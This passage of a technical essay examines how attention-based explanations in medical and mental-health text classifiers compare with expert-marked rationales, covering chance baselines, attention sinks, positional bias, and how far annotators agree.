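| Two of the four tokens are marked | pass | pass | 0.25 |
| The four tokens cover half the rationale | fail | pass | 0.03 |

The perfect span recall is less impressive given that random picks would get 0.44. The AUPRC is only a little above chance, which is 0.35, the average for random rankings. Researchers often use the share of marked tokens as the chance level instead, here 0.25, but this is too low for short texts because a marked token that happens to come first gets a precision of 1.

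### Chance levels for the AO score

The published averages for WellXplain are 112 words per post and 25 per rationale. If you draw four words at random from such a post, the probability that at least two belong to the rationale is 0.215. The smaller models' average AO scores were below this chance level, at 0.14 with cross-entropy and 0.19 with gambler's loss.

This calculation assumes that each word is one token, that every token is equally likely to be selected, and that every post and rationale has the average length. It also assumes that the 50% refers to the four tokens, and it ignores the limit on input length.

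The limit was 64 tokens for most models and 256 for two. If cutting a 112-word post to 64 tokens keeps the whole rationale, 25 of those 64 tokens are marked, and the probability of two or more hits rises to 0.51. If the cut removes marked and unmarked words in equal proportion, about 14 marked tokens remain and the probability is 0.21. The chance level therefore depends heavily on where the rationale falls in the post.

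However, the published lengths are probably character counts, and the true averages are about 24 words per post and 4.5 per rationale. The next table gives the chance of passing for a 24-word post under both readings of the 50% rule.

| Marked words out of 24 | Two of the four tokens must be marked | The four tokens must cover half the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
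| 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.70 | impossible |

If two of the four tokens must be marked, chance is about 0.15 for an average post, halfway between the values for four and five marked words. Variation in rationale length changes this somewhat: if half the rationales had two words and half had seven, the average would be 0.17. The average AO scores of 0.14 and 0.19 are again close to chance, but the best models, at 0.26 and 0.28, are clearly above it.

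If the tokens must cover at least half the rationale, longer rationales are generally harder to match by chance, so a single figure for an average post is not very useful. Going from four marked words to five cuts the chance of passing from 0.11 to 0.02, because the test then requires three hits instead of two. A better estimate would average the probabilities calculated for each post, which anyone with the dataset and the model's tokenizer could do.

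The chance level also depends on which tokens are in the random draw. If a program fills every input up to 64 tokens and the draw includes the filler, a post with five marked tokens has a chance level of only 0.03. Models normally give filler tokens no attention, so a fair baseline should leave them out. But it should include full stops and start-of-text markers, since these can receive attention.

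Random picks would average well above zero at any plausible chance level. At a chance level of 0.215, about 133 of the 618 test posts would pass, and at 0.15 about 93 would. If the zeros for LLaMA and MedAlpaca are correct, their attention found the marked words less often than random picking would. This can happen if the highest attention regularly goes to tokens that experts almost never mark, or if a program error prevents matches.

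### Comparing datasets

Chance levels vary so much between datasets that raw scores aren't comparable. In the pathology reports, random highlights would have a precision of about 0.04 at all three attention thresholds, because that is the mean share of marked words. If "coverage" had meant the share of the rationale that the highlights include, chance would have been 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 respectively.

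In medical coding, random selection scores close to zero. Beckh and colleagues give an average of around 2,000 words per record and about two tokens per piece of evidence, so a random word would be right about once in a thousand tries. In Edin and colleagues' experiments, a random baseline had an F1 of 0.004 and a precision at 5 of about 0.001. The attention of a model trained without marked evidence scored 0.37 and 0.29 on the same measures, so its F1 was about 90 times the random result. By contrast, an AO score of 0.26 is less than twice the chance level for an average WellXplain post.

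The chance score also depends on how much evidence annotators are told to mark. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) introduced a set of hospital records with about 2.4 marked passages per diagnosis code, compared with 1.2 in MDACE. If the passages and records are of similar length in both datasets, random highlights would have about twice the precision on the newer one, and a model could appear to improve just because it was tested there instead of on MDACE.

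The ERASER results from 2019 show the problem across seven datasets. The models had a single attention layer on top of a text encoder. The last column, (attention − random)/(1 − random), gives attention's improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement.

| Dataset | Tokens per text | Random AUPRC | Attention AUPRC | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trial reports | 4,761 | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.50 |
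| Yes/no questions on Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.49 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.21 |
| Fact checking | 327 | 0.244 | 0.235 | −0.01 |
| Reading comprehension | 303 | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.07 |
| Commonsense questions | 28 | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.03 |
| Pairs of sentences | 16 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.06 |

Attention had its highest raw score, 0.606, on commonsense questions, where random scores did almost as well. Its raw score was lower on clinical trial reports, but its gain over chance was largest there. It did no better than random on fact checking. Mihaila's 2026 results for BERT were similarly mixed.

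The formula for the last column has the same form as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between annotators for chance. If a measure has a ceiling below 1, that ceiling should replace the 1 in the formula. The correction makes datasets easier to compare but doesn't make them equivalent, because finding a drug name in a hospital record may be easier than finding the reason behind a commonsense answer.

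A baseline can also simply mark every token. *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2019) used pairs of sentences in which annotators had highlighted the words that explained how the two were related. Marking every token gave a precision of 18.5% for the first sentence and 35.2% for the second, which are the shares of tokens that annotators had highlighted. Marking only the tokens with attention above a threshold gave 20.0% and 46.7%, which is hardly better than chance for the first sentence and somewhat better for the second.

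Attention compares worse on F1. Marking every word gives 100% recall, so the F1 scores for that baseline work out to about 0.31 and 0.52, while attention scored 0.20 and 0.40. LIME, applied to the same model, beat the baseline with 0.54 and 0.62. In short texts with many marked words, highlighting more words tends to raise F1, so a study that reports only F1 should include this baseline.

### How certain a zero is

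A model that passes none of n posts may still have a true pass rate above zero. If that rate is p, the probability of no passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n unless n is very small. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

For 618 posts, the bound is 0.5%. A printed score of 0.00 could also be rounded down from as many as three passes, which would raise the bound to about 1.3%. Both bounds are below the chance levels for typical posts. With 20 posts, the bound would be 14%, so a score of zero would be compatible with random picking.

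The bound assumes that the posts are independent. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the original posts were split into sentences and short paragraphs and then shuffled, so the test set may contain several fragments by the same writer. If the 618 fragments held only as much information as 100 independent posts, the bound would be 3%.

It also covers only the choice of posts, not programming errors or differences between training runs, which can be large. When Edin and colleagues trained the same model ten times with different random seeds, the standard deviation of attention's F1 was about 5 percentage points.

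### Random baselines over a range of thresholds

A formula can give the chance score for simple scoring rules, but simulation works for any rule. For each text, the program repeatedly draws as many random tokens as the model highlighted and scores each draw the same way as the model's highlights. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) provide a good example in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, though they didn't study expert rationales. They asked whether the words that help a language model predict a reader's brain activity are the same ones that help it predict the next word.

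For each task they took the smallest set of words that accounted for a given share of the total importance, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets. They repeated this for 15 shares between 1% and 98%, and for each share they also drew 100 pairs of random sets of the same sizes as the real ones.

At shares below 10%, random sets had almost no overlap, while the real sets had an IoU of around 0.1 to 0.2. At 98%, the real IoU was above 0.8, but both sets contained so much of the text that a high value was inevitable. Two random sets that each contain half of a long text have an IoU of about 0.33, and if each contains 90%, the IoU is about 0.82. A low IoU at a strict threshold can therefore be better evidence of agreement than a high IoU at a loose threshold.

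Proietti and colleagues then compared the area under the whole IoU curve with the area for random sets, so their conclusion didn't depend on one threshold. One could do the same for AO scores by highlighting one, two, four, eight and sixteen tokens. A model whose attention goes to a start-of-text marker and three punctuation marks would score zero at four tokens but might score well above chance at eight.

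Uniform random picks are also a weak baseline. Experts mostly mark content words, so any method that favors nouns and verbs over "the" and "and" will score higher than random picks, even if its choices have nothing to do with the label. The invented post has nine content words, four of them marked: "lost", "job", "bills" and "mount". Drawing four words at random from those nine gives at least two hits 64% of the time, compared with 25% for a draw from all 20 tokens.

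Clustering in the model's attention can also change how much overlap chance would give. In a 24-word post with five adjacent marked words in the middle, four words chosen at random include at least two marked ones 18% of the time, while a random run of four adjacent words does so 29% of the time. A random baseline should therefore match the model's highlights in number and, if possible, in spacing and type of word. WellDunn reports its AO scores without a random baseline.

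## Where attention goes when it misses the expert's words

When attention misses the expert's words, it is most likely to go to full stops, start-of-text markers and the opening words of a post. Transformers often give these tokens high weights for reasons unrelated to the label, and some ways of combining the weights increase those weights further. But a full stop with a high weight can also carry information from words the expert marked.

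### Special tokens and attention sinks

Special tokens are the markers that software adds to a text and tokens without letters or digits, such as full stops. They mean little to a reader, but they often receive a lot of attention because the softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text matches the query.

When a head that links adjectives to their nouns processes the word "and" in a 20-token post, no key matches the query. If all 20 scores were equal, each token would get a weight of 0.05, and the head would add a blend of the whole post to the vector for "and". A model can avoid this if one token has a key that scores fairly high with almost every query and a value close to zero. That token then gets most of the weight when no other key matches, and the head adds almost nothing. A token that gets a lot of attention regardless of the text's content is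 called an attention sink.

Suppose the sink scores 6 with every query, and the other tokens score 0 unless they match. In a row with no match, the sink gets a weight of 0.96. If a matching noun scores 9, it gets 0.95 and the sink's weight falls to 0.05. If the post has only one adjective, the sink's average weight over all 20 rows is 0.91 and the noun's is 0.05. The head gave the noun most of the weight in the adjective's row, but the average mostly reflects the 19 rows with no match.

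In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that many attention heads in BERT concentrated on the separator, a marker at the end of the text. They suggested that this works as a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao, Tian and colleagues named such tokens "attention sinks". They found that decoders rely on the first few tokens as sinks, and that line breaks in those positions work almost as well as the original words.

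The pattern also appears in medical classifiers. In 2022, Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues trained an Italian version of BERT on 5,752 chest CT reports and sorted its 144 heads by behavior (*On the Behaviour of BERT's Attention for the Classification of Medical Reports*). For each token, they measured how close its attention was to falling entirely on the separator. In most heads of the last layers, at least half the tokens were close to that extreme. Studies that use attention only from the last layer therefore take it from where sinks are especially common. The researchers chose their cutoffs by inspecting reports from one hospital, so the exact groupings might differ elsewhere.

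Sinks distort the AO score especially badly because the score always uses exactly four tokens. The next table is for a hypothetical 24-word post with five marked words, under a rule that two of the four tokens must be marked. Special tokens fill some of the four places, and random words from the post fill the rest.

| Places filled by special tokens | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
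| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 |

If special tokens fill three of the four places, the post fails even if the fourth token is the best possible choice. (If the rule instead requires the four tokens to cover half the rationale, the post can pass only when the rationale has one or two tokens.) RoBERTa's tokenizer adds a marker at the start and end of each text, so those two markers and one full stop would be enough to fail every post.

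This could explain why RoBERTa scored 0.00 in WellDunn even though Garg's LIME test found that a RoBERTa classifier was sensitive to the marked words. LIME scores only the words of the post, so special tokens can't displace them. Anyone rerunning the WellDunn code could test this by removing special tokens before choosing the top four tokens.

### Early tokens in decoders

In a decoder, averaging the columns of the attention matrix favors early tokens even if the model has no sink. The simplest case to work through is one in which each token attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens. The token at position i then divides its attention among i tokens and gives each of them 1/i. The token at position j receives attention only from positions j to N, where N is the length of the text, so its column average is

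s(j) = (1/N) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N)

The sum for the first token has all N terms, from 1 down to 1/N. The sum for the last token has only the term 1/N. Dividing one average by the other gives

s(1)/s(N) = N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

With 64 tokens, the sum in brackets is 4.74, so the first token's score is about 304 times the last one's. The first five scores are 0.074, 0.059, 0.051, 0.045 and 0.042, and the last is 0.0002. Each step to the right removes a positive term from the sum, so the scores fall from left to right and the top four tokens are always the first four, whatever the words are.

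Real attention isn't uniform, so a later token can still reach the top four. To do so, a token at position 20 would need about 2.4 times its score under uniform attention, and one at position 40 about six times its own.

LLaMA's tokenizer normally puts a start-of-text marker first, so under uniform attention the top four tokens would be the marker and the first three tokens of the post. They would miss the rationale "unemployed woman" in Garg's post, because those words come later. WellDunn does not report whether it averaged the columns this way, so we can't tell whether the position effect contributed to the zeros for LLaMA and MedAlpaca.

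The effect alone might not produce a zero. If five adjacent marked words were equally likely to start at any position where they fit in a 24-word post, they would include at least two of the first three words 10% of the time. A score near zero would also require that annotators rarely mark the opening words, which is plausible for posts that begin with "I" or "I'm" and would be easy to check by counting how often they do in the dataset.

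Dividing the total attention a token receives by the number of rows that can attend to it removes most of the bias, but not all. In the uniform case with 64 tokens, the first token scores 0.074 and the last 0.016, a ratio of 4.7, because early rows split their attention among fewer tokens. Multiplying row i by i before averaging removes the remaining bias, since it makes every weight in the uniform case equal to 1. Using only the final token's row also avoids the bias.

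Attention rollout makes the position effect worse. The first token in a decoder can attend only to itself, so when rollout traces attention back through the layers, any weight that reaches the first token stays there. Suppose every layer has the masked matrix for "cut my hours". The share of "cut" in the final row rises from 0.34 after one layer to 0.56 after two and 0.99 after twelve. The expert marked "cut", but a start-of-text marker in the same position would get the same share.

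In an example from mental health, *PRiME* applied rollout to MentaLLaMA-7B and found that the start-of-text marker got the highest score. It attributed this to an attention sink and switched to adding up the layers, the measure that gave high scores to full stops. A sink may well have contributed, but rollout over many layers of a decoder would favor the first token even without one.

### Full stops that hold information from other words

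The model mixes information between positions, so a full stop's vector in the last layer may contain mostly information from content words. A full stop with a high attention weight therefore isn't necessarily a sink.

Suppose that in the post about the rent, the full stop gives 60% of its attention in each layer to "rent", 20% to "hours" and 20% to itself. Suppose also, as rollout does, that each layer keeps half of the old vector and fills the other half with what attention brings in. If the vectors for "rent" and "hours" don't change, the full stop's own share of its vector falls to 60% after one layer and 13% after four, when "rent" makes up 65% and "hours" 22%. If the last layer gives the full stop its highest weight, the classifier is drawing mainly on two words that the expert marked, but an overlap score counts a miss.

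These shares only measure where the vector's contents came from. A transformer also changes each vector between attention layers, so the shares can't measure how much of the meaning of "rent" remains.

The attention weight alone doesn't show whether a full stop adds almost nothing or holds information about the rent. A researcher could check the length of the full stop's value vector, which should be close to zero for a sink. They could also replace the vector at that position with one from an unrelated post and see if the predicted label changes.

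In a decoder, the mask prevents the first token, a start-of-text marker, from drawing on any later token, so its vector is the same for every post and can't contain information about any of them. If the highest weights in LLaMA and MedAlpaca went to that marker, mixing can't explain those misses. Mixing remains a possible explanation when the highest weight goes to a full stop at the end of a post, because that token can draw on everything before it.

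### Heads that do different jobs

Averaging attention over heads can hide the ones that matter for an explanation. In their radiology classifier, Putelli and colleagues found a head in the sixth layer that linked words with related meanings. It connected "left" to "right" in 99.9% of 1,784 cases. A head in the seventh layer linked "lesions" to the "no" that negated it in 86% of more than 800 cases, which could matter for a diagnosis.

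In two of the last layer's heads, almost every token attended only to itself, which is much less useful for an explanation. Averaging the columns of such a head gives every token the same score. In the classification token's row, which many studies use, nearly all the weight is on the classification token itself.

Averaging attention across heads can easily hide a single informative head. Suppose one of BERT's 144 heads gives "rent" a weight of 0.90 and the other 143 give it 0.01. The average is 0.016, so a full stop with a weight of 0.02 in every head would rank above it.

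An alternative to averaging is to learn which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do this with deletion tests on language models that generate text. Their method, AT2, works as follows:

1. Take a set of training texts, delete random parts of each one, and record how the probability of the model's original output changes.
2. Record how much attention each part receives from each head while the model generates the output.
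3. Find one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of the attention predicts the effects of the deletions as well as possible.
4. For a new text, combine the attention weights with the same coefficients. This step needs no further deletions.

The score for a part of the text is therefore

score = Σ θ(l, h) × a(l, h)

where a(l, h) is the attention it receives from head h in layer l, and θ(l, h) is that head's coefficient. If all the coefficients are equal, the method gives the same ranking as a plain average.

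Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate how heads differ with an example in which Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the kicker's three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Two other heads focused on seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

AT2 performed about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new text, and was several times more efficient. It also worked where simple averaging was quite inaccurate. The evaluations involved tracing generated answers back to a supplied document or to the model's own intermediate reasoning. Researchers could also apply AT2 to a model that writes its label as text, but they would first need to run deletion tests on suitable posts.

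Mihaila also keeps the heads separate. The full version of the network that predicts human marks uses 24 numbers per token, two for each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, with one for each direction of attention.

The two methods learn from different evidence, so Mihaila's shows how well attention can predict what annotators would mark, while AT2 shows how well it can predict which deletions would change the model's output. If a pathology classifier relied on a clinic's name, AT2 should give that name a high score, and the resulting low overlap with the experts' highlights would be correct.

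### Special tokens in hospital discharge summaries

Edin and colleagues' evidence on special tokens and mixing comes from a clinical model that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. The model is a modified version of PLM-ICD, an encoder with a separate row of attention weights for each code. Its final attention layer has no mask and only one head, so neither the position effect nor averaging over heads can explain its misses.

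Across ten training runs, attention had an average F1 of 36.6% against the marked evidence in 61 summaries. Special tokens, defined here as tokens without letters or digits, made up 32.2% of all tokens in the summaries but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. A method that highlights many special tokens will therefore miss much of the evidence.

Special tokens received much more attention in some of the ten training runs than in others. The larger their share of the top five tokens, the lower attention's F1 for the evidence, with a correlation of −0.89. That F1 had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across the runs, although the models were almost equally good at assigning codes, where the standard deviation in F1 was 0.3 points. Two models can therefore make equally accurate predictions and have quite different overlap scores just because they were trained from different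 seeds. RoBERTa's AO score of 0.00 may be just as sensitive to the seed.

Edin and colleagues suspect that mixing causes much of this variation. Training rewards the model for assigning the right codes but doesn't penalize the encoder for storing the relevant information at a full stop instead of at the diagnosis. Where the information is stored can therefore change from run to run.

A second correlation is consistent with this idea. In runs with more special tokens in the top five, masking the tokens with the highest attention had less effect on the model's predictions (a correlation of −0.86). If the vector at a full stop contains information from "endocarditis", the encoder can still get that information when the full stop is masked, because "endocarditis" remains in the text. But masking a sink would also have little effect, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

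The researchers then set the scores of all special tokens to zero for attention, a gradient method called InputXGrad, and AttInGrad, a new method that combines the two. The table shows the average F1 scores in percent.

| Method | All tokens | Special tokens set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 | 40.2 |
| InputXGrad | 31.6 | 31.7 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 42.4 |

Removing special tokens clearly helped attention, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 5.4 to 3.9 points. But F1 was still only 40.2%, so many misses remained. Setting a full stop's score to zero removes a false highlight, but it doesn't transfer that score to the words whose information the full stop may hold. Attention can also miss the evidence by highlighting ordinary words that the coder didn't mark.

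AttInGrad multiplies two scores for each token. The first is the attention weight. The second, from InputXGrad, shows how sensitive the code's output is to the token's original input vector. For token n and code j, the formula is

AttInGrad = A(j, n) × ‖x(n) ⊙ ∂f(j)/∂x(n)‖

Here A(j, n) is the attention weight, x(n) is the token's input vector, and f(j) is the model's output for the code. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the double bars give the length of the resulting vector.

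The gradient refers to the token before mixing, while the attention weight refers to its position after mixing. Multiplying them favors tokens that score high on both. For example, a full stop with an attention weight of 0.30 and a gradient score of 0.05 gets 0.015. "Endocarditis", with an attention weight of 0.15 and a gradient score of 0.40, gets 0.060 and ranks higher.

AttInGrad's F1 was about five points higher than attention's, and close to the 42.2% that attention reached in a model trained on marked evidence. It also left only 3.0% of codes without any highlighted token, compared with 21.1% for attention. Filtering out special tokens explains only part of the gain, because AttInGrad was still about two points ahead when the researchers set those tokens to zero for both methods.

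Attention rollout should in principle correct for mixing, but it did very badly, with an F1 of 3.1%, against 0.4% for random scores. It found 24% of the marked tokens, but only 1.7% of the tokens it highlighted were marked. Averaging and multiplying the encoder's layers evidently spread the scores too widely to be useful.

Attention also matched the expert's evidence less well when the model missed the diagnosis. Its F1 was 39.6% for codes the model predicted correctly and 27.7% for codes it should have predicted but didn't. For 47% of the missed codes, no token scored high enough to be highlighted. An average that includes wrong predictions therefore mixes attention's misses on correctly predicted codes with its misses on codes the model failed to predict.

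All these results come from one hospital and one type of model. In a second experiment, Edin and colleagues trained on a larger set of records and tested on 242 summaries. Attention's average F1 was almost the same, at 36.4%, but the standard deviation between seeds was only 2.7 points. How much the scores vary between seeds is therefore less certain than their average.

### Whole sentences in Italian radiology reports

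*Attention-Based Explanation in a Deep Learning Model For Classifying Radiology Reports* (Putelli, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) compared attention with expert marks, sentence by sentence, in Italian chest CT reports. The study used a recurrent network with a single attention layer to identify reports that described a suspected tumor. Putelli's doctoral thesis, *Attention Mechanism e Interpretabilità del Deep Learning per il Natural Language Processing*, gives the detailed results.

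The comparison used 346 reports with marked evidence, none of which were in the training data. Putelli rescaled the attention weights in each report so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, and averaged them over each sentence. Sentences with an average above 0.75 counted as important. They contained 80.2% of the marked passages, while sentences with an average below 0.4 contained 8.9%.

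But more than half of all sentences counted as important, so about 57% of the marked passages would have been in important sentences even if they had been equally likely to appear in any sentence. The table shows how the results change with the threshold.

| Threshold for an important sentence | Marked passages in important sentences | Share of sentences that are important |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 88.9% | 67.5% |
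| 0.75 | 80.2% | 56.6% |
| 0.95 | 58.2% | 39.3% |

At all three thresholds, important sentences contained 1.3 to 1.5 times as many marked passages as expected by chance. The association is modest, and the chance baseline ignores sentence length. Long sentences have more room for marked passages, so if attention favored long sentences, the true chance level would be higher.

Scoring by sentence avoids some of the problems with special tokens and mixing. If attention falls on a full stop or a neighboring word instead of the marked finding, the right sentence can still count as important. But the highlights are too broad to explain much. The average marked passage had about four tokens. In a 120-word report with one such passage, highlighting 57% of the words would give a precision of at most 0.06. Putelli acknowledges that showing a doctor more than half of a report isn't a very informative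 explanation.

Attention also changed with the model's task. For a classifier that distinguished first examinations from follow-ups, the number of important sentences fell by more than 500, and the number with low attention rose by more than 1,000. In one report, the highest weights were on an opening passage that mentioned comparison with an earlier scan and on later sentences that described findings as unchanged. These are sensible cues for recognizing a follow-up, but they would count as misses if compared with an expert's rationale for cancer. Researchers therefore need to compare attention with marks that experts made for the same label.

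Even when the label is right, the expert's marks may leave out relevant details. In *Language Models for Hierarchical Classification of Radiology Reports with Attention Mechanisms*, Olivato, Putelli and colleagues explain that one physician annotated all 346 reports and often marked a finding without its characteristics. A nodule with clear, rounded margins may be benign, while irregular margins can point to cancer. If the physician marked only "nodule" and the model attended only to "irregular margins", the token-level overlap score would be zero, even though the model attended to the detail that mattered for the diagnosis.

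## How good a standard the expert's words are

An overlap score treats the expert's marks as the right answer. If the model highlights any other word, that counts as an error, even if a second expert would have marked the word. The best test of this assumption comes from medical coding, where researchers have compared different people's marks on the same records and checked by hand the model's highlights that shared no tokens with the marks.

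### Sufficient and complete evidence

Medical coders read a patient's record and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing. For *MDACE*, professional coders highlighted the words that supported each code in the records of 302 intensive care admissions. Coders know which written statements justify a code under the billing rules, but they are not clinicians, and a doctor explaining the same diagnosis might point to other words.

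Two teams marked evidence under different instructions. The inpatient team covered all 302 admissions and marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify each code. Under its guidelines, coders were to work as they would in real life and move on once they felt comfortable with a code. A team that specializes in doctors' fees covered 52 of the same admissions and marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supported a code. On average, the inpatient team marked 13 passages for 11 codes per admission (about 1.2 per code), and the fee team marked 107 passages for 31 codes (about 3.4 per code).

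A highlight outside the expert's marks is probably wrong if the marks are complete, but if they are only sufficient, it may be as good as the passage the coder chose before moving on. *MDACE* tested the same type of model on both kinds of marks. When highlights no longer had to be in the same place as the marks, token F1 rose from 37.2% to 52.5% on the sufficient evidence, but only from 36.5% to 41.4% on the complete evidence. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different notes and codes, but it suggests that many apparent misses on the sufficient evidence were other mentions of the same thing.

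### How far experts agree

Sufficient evidence should be part of the complete evidence. Beckh and colleagues checked this on the 118 notes that both teams had marked. The teams shared 331 codes, and the sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence for only 55 of them, or 17%. Beckh and colleagues call their test a "strict subset", which could mean that they did not count codes for which both teams marked exactly the same words. If so, 17% understates the agreement. If not, then for 276 codes the inpatient coders marked something that the team looking for complete evidence did not.

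*MDACE* also reports agreement within each team. Before the main work began, two coders independently marked the same three charts. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for the inpatient coders and 0.24 for the fee coders. The coders then discussed their differences, a supervisor settled any that remained, and alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. A model's highlights get no such discussion, so 0.53 and 0.24 are the fairer comparison, though three charts are a small sample.

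Much of the early disagreement was harmless. Often two coders had marked the same diagnosis in different places, or one had coded a symptom that billing doesn't require. Other differences were errors. For example, a fee coder with little experience gave the wrong code for "traumatic 6th nerve palsy".

Some marks are also incomplete. The *MDACE* researchers found "effusions" marked where they thought the evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions", and their software couldn't link separate passages as one piece of evidence. In an example from Beckh and colleagues, a patient had smoked for seven years "in the distant past", and the coder marked only those last four words as evidence of past nicotine dependence. A model that highlighted only "smoked" would have zero overlap, although that word is more informative than the marked phrase.

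Annotators with medical training can still disagree about which words support a code. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, an annotator with a bachelor's degree in medicine marked 150 hospital discharge summaries. A second annotator, with a master's degree in medicine, marked the evidence for some of the codes in 13 of them. Both knew the codes in advance and were told to highlight everything that supported them. The F1 between their marks was 53% for tokens and 32% for spans. The second annotator marked far more text, including 80% of the first annotator's tokens, while the first marked only 44% of the second's.

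Some of the span mismatches in that study were trivial. One annotator marked "rib fractures" and the other "Right-sided rib fractures". Both marked "MRSA UTI", but the program counted a mismatch, apparently because one selection included a trailing space. Some of the marks are also questionable. The evidence marked for long-term use of anticoagulants includes aspirin and Plavix, which are antiplatelet drugs with their own ICD codes.

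Sometimes the text contains no evidence to mark. The annotators found no support for about 8% of the codes the hospital had assigned. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model search the much larger collection these summaries came from. It found no supporting passage for 21% of 1.77 million code assignments. Hospital coders had worked from the full chart, but the public data include only the discharge summary. If a model correctly predicts a code that the summary doesn't support, there is no expert evidence for its highlights to match.

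### The same meaning in different tokens

Beckh and colleagues examined cases in which a model's highlights shared no tokens with the coder's evidence. The highlights still matched the evidence in meaning in 46% of these cases for one model, which had been trained on marked evidence, and in 53% for the other.

Two of the researchers, who had basic medical knowledge, made these judgments. They required every token in the coder's evidence to have an equivalent in the highlight, so they probably rejected some reasonable matches. But they compared the words without the surrounding text, so they may also have accepted some matches that had a different meaning in context. The highlights came from AttInGrad, which combines attention with gradients, so the shares could differ for attention alone.

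Each row of the next table shows two expressions from the coding studies that can support the same code. If the coder marked one and the model highlighted the other, the token-overlap score would be zero.

| Cause | Coder's mark | Model's highlight | Would ignoring position help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated mention | "hypertension" | "hypertension", elsewhere in the record | yes |
| Abbreviation | "hypertension" | "HTN" | no |
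| Different form of a word | "obesity" | "obese" | no |
| Different medical term | "asystole" | "cardiac arrest" | no |
| Brand name and generic name | "plavix" | "Clopidogrel" | no |
| Paraphrase | "smoking history" | "former smoker" | no |

Repeated mentions alone can greatly lower overlap scores. Suppose a record mentions hypertension four times, the coder marks one mention, and a model highlights one. If each chooses independently and at random, the overlap is zero in 75% of such records, even though both always choose the same word. A model that highlights all four mentions will always include the coder's choice, but its precision is only 0.25. Beckh and colleagues found that models often highlight several mentions.

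Scoring only the first mention may not solve this problem. Beckh and colleagues expected that coders who needed only sufficient evidence would mark it where it first appeared, since people read from top to bottom. But the sufficient evidence was no closer to the start of the documents than the complete evidence.

A list of synonyms would help with some codes but not others. Beckh and colleagues found only eight different wordings in the 133 marked passages for the most common hypertension code, but 19 in the 20 passages for past nicotine dependence. The mental health posts in WellDunn are probably more like the nicotine example, because people describe their troubles in their own words. Repeated mentions should matter much less in WellDunn, since a typical post has only 24 words. The figures of 46% and 53% therefore can't be applied directly to the WellDunn results.

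In other cases, experts may disagree about whether a highlight counts as evidence. The models that Beckh and colleagues tested sometimes highlighted "acyclovir" along with "shingles", or "anxiety" along with "depression". Acyclovir is a treatment for shingles, but doctors also prescribe it for other infections, and a drug given after the diagnosis can't explain the diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues therefore doubt that drug names should count. The annotators of the 150 discharge summaries did mark medications as evidence, so the same highlight could be counted as an error on one dataset and as correct on the other.

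### Free-text rationales

All these problems are worse with free-text rationales. The rationale for the invented post about the rent, "reduced work has left the writer short of money", shares only the word "the" with the post, so attention on "the" would count as a match and attention on "hours" and "rent" would not.

Matching a rationale to a passage in the text is difficult even when the wording is almost the same. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, the researchers asked language models to copy evidence from hospital records word for word. They repeated the instruction three times in the prompt, and the models still changed some of the passages. To find the original of a changed passage, the researchers compared it with candidate passages from the record using the formula

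score = |G ∩ C| / |G| + |G ∩ C| / |C|

Here G is the set of tokens in the model's version, C is the set in the candidate, and G ∩ C is the set they share. The highest possible score is 2, and the researchers kept only matches above 1.7. If a model writes "diagnosis type 2 diabetes" and the record has "diagnosis diabetes", the score is 2/4 + 2/2 = 1.5, so the program discards the match. A lower threshold would keep it but would also let in more false matches. Lowering the threshold would not help with the free-text rationale about money, which would score close to zero against every passage in the post.

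### Matching by meaning

Zhang and colleagues scored highlights by their meaning as well as by their tokens. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write out the evidence in a record and then assign the codes. They trained one version on 248 annotated documents and another on those documents plus about 200,000 short passages paired with codes. They compared each version's evidence with the coders' marks in MDACE at two intersection over union (IoU) thresholds, then used GPT-5.1 to pair passages that referred to the same clinical finding.

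| Measure | Documents only | Documents and short passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, IoU above 0 | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Hit rate, IoU above 0.5 | 47.0% | 54.2% |
| Recall by meaning | 64.6% | 73.9% |
| F1 by meaning | 67.4% | 71.9% |

Changing the IoU threshold moved the hit rate by about 20 points for both versions. Matching passages by meaning instead of token overlap made little difference to the more lenient hit rate. Recall was 73.9% by meaning and 74.5% when passages only had to share one token. One reason may be that GPT-5.1 followed stricter rules in some ways. It merged repeated findings, allowed each passage only one partner, and rejected contradictions such as an injury on the wrong side of the body. By contrast, a single shared token, even "left" or "of", gives an IoU above 0.

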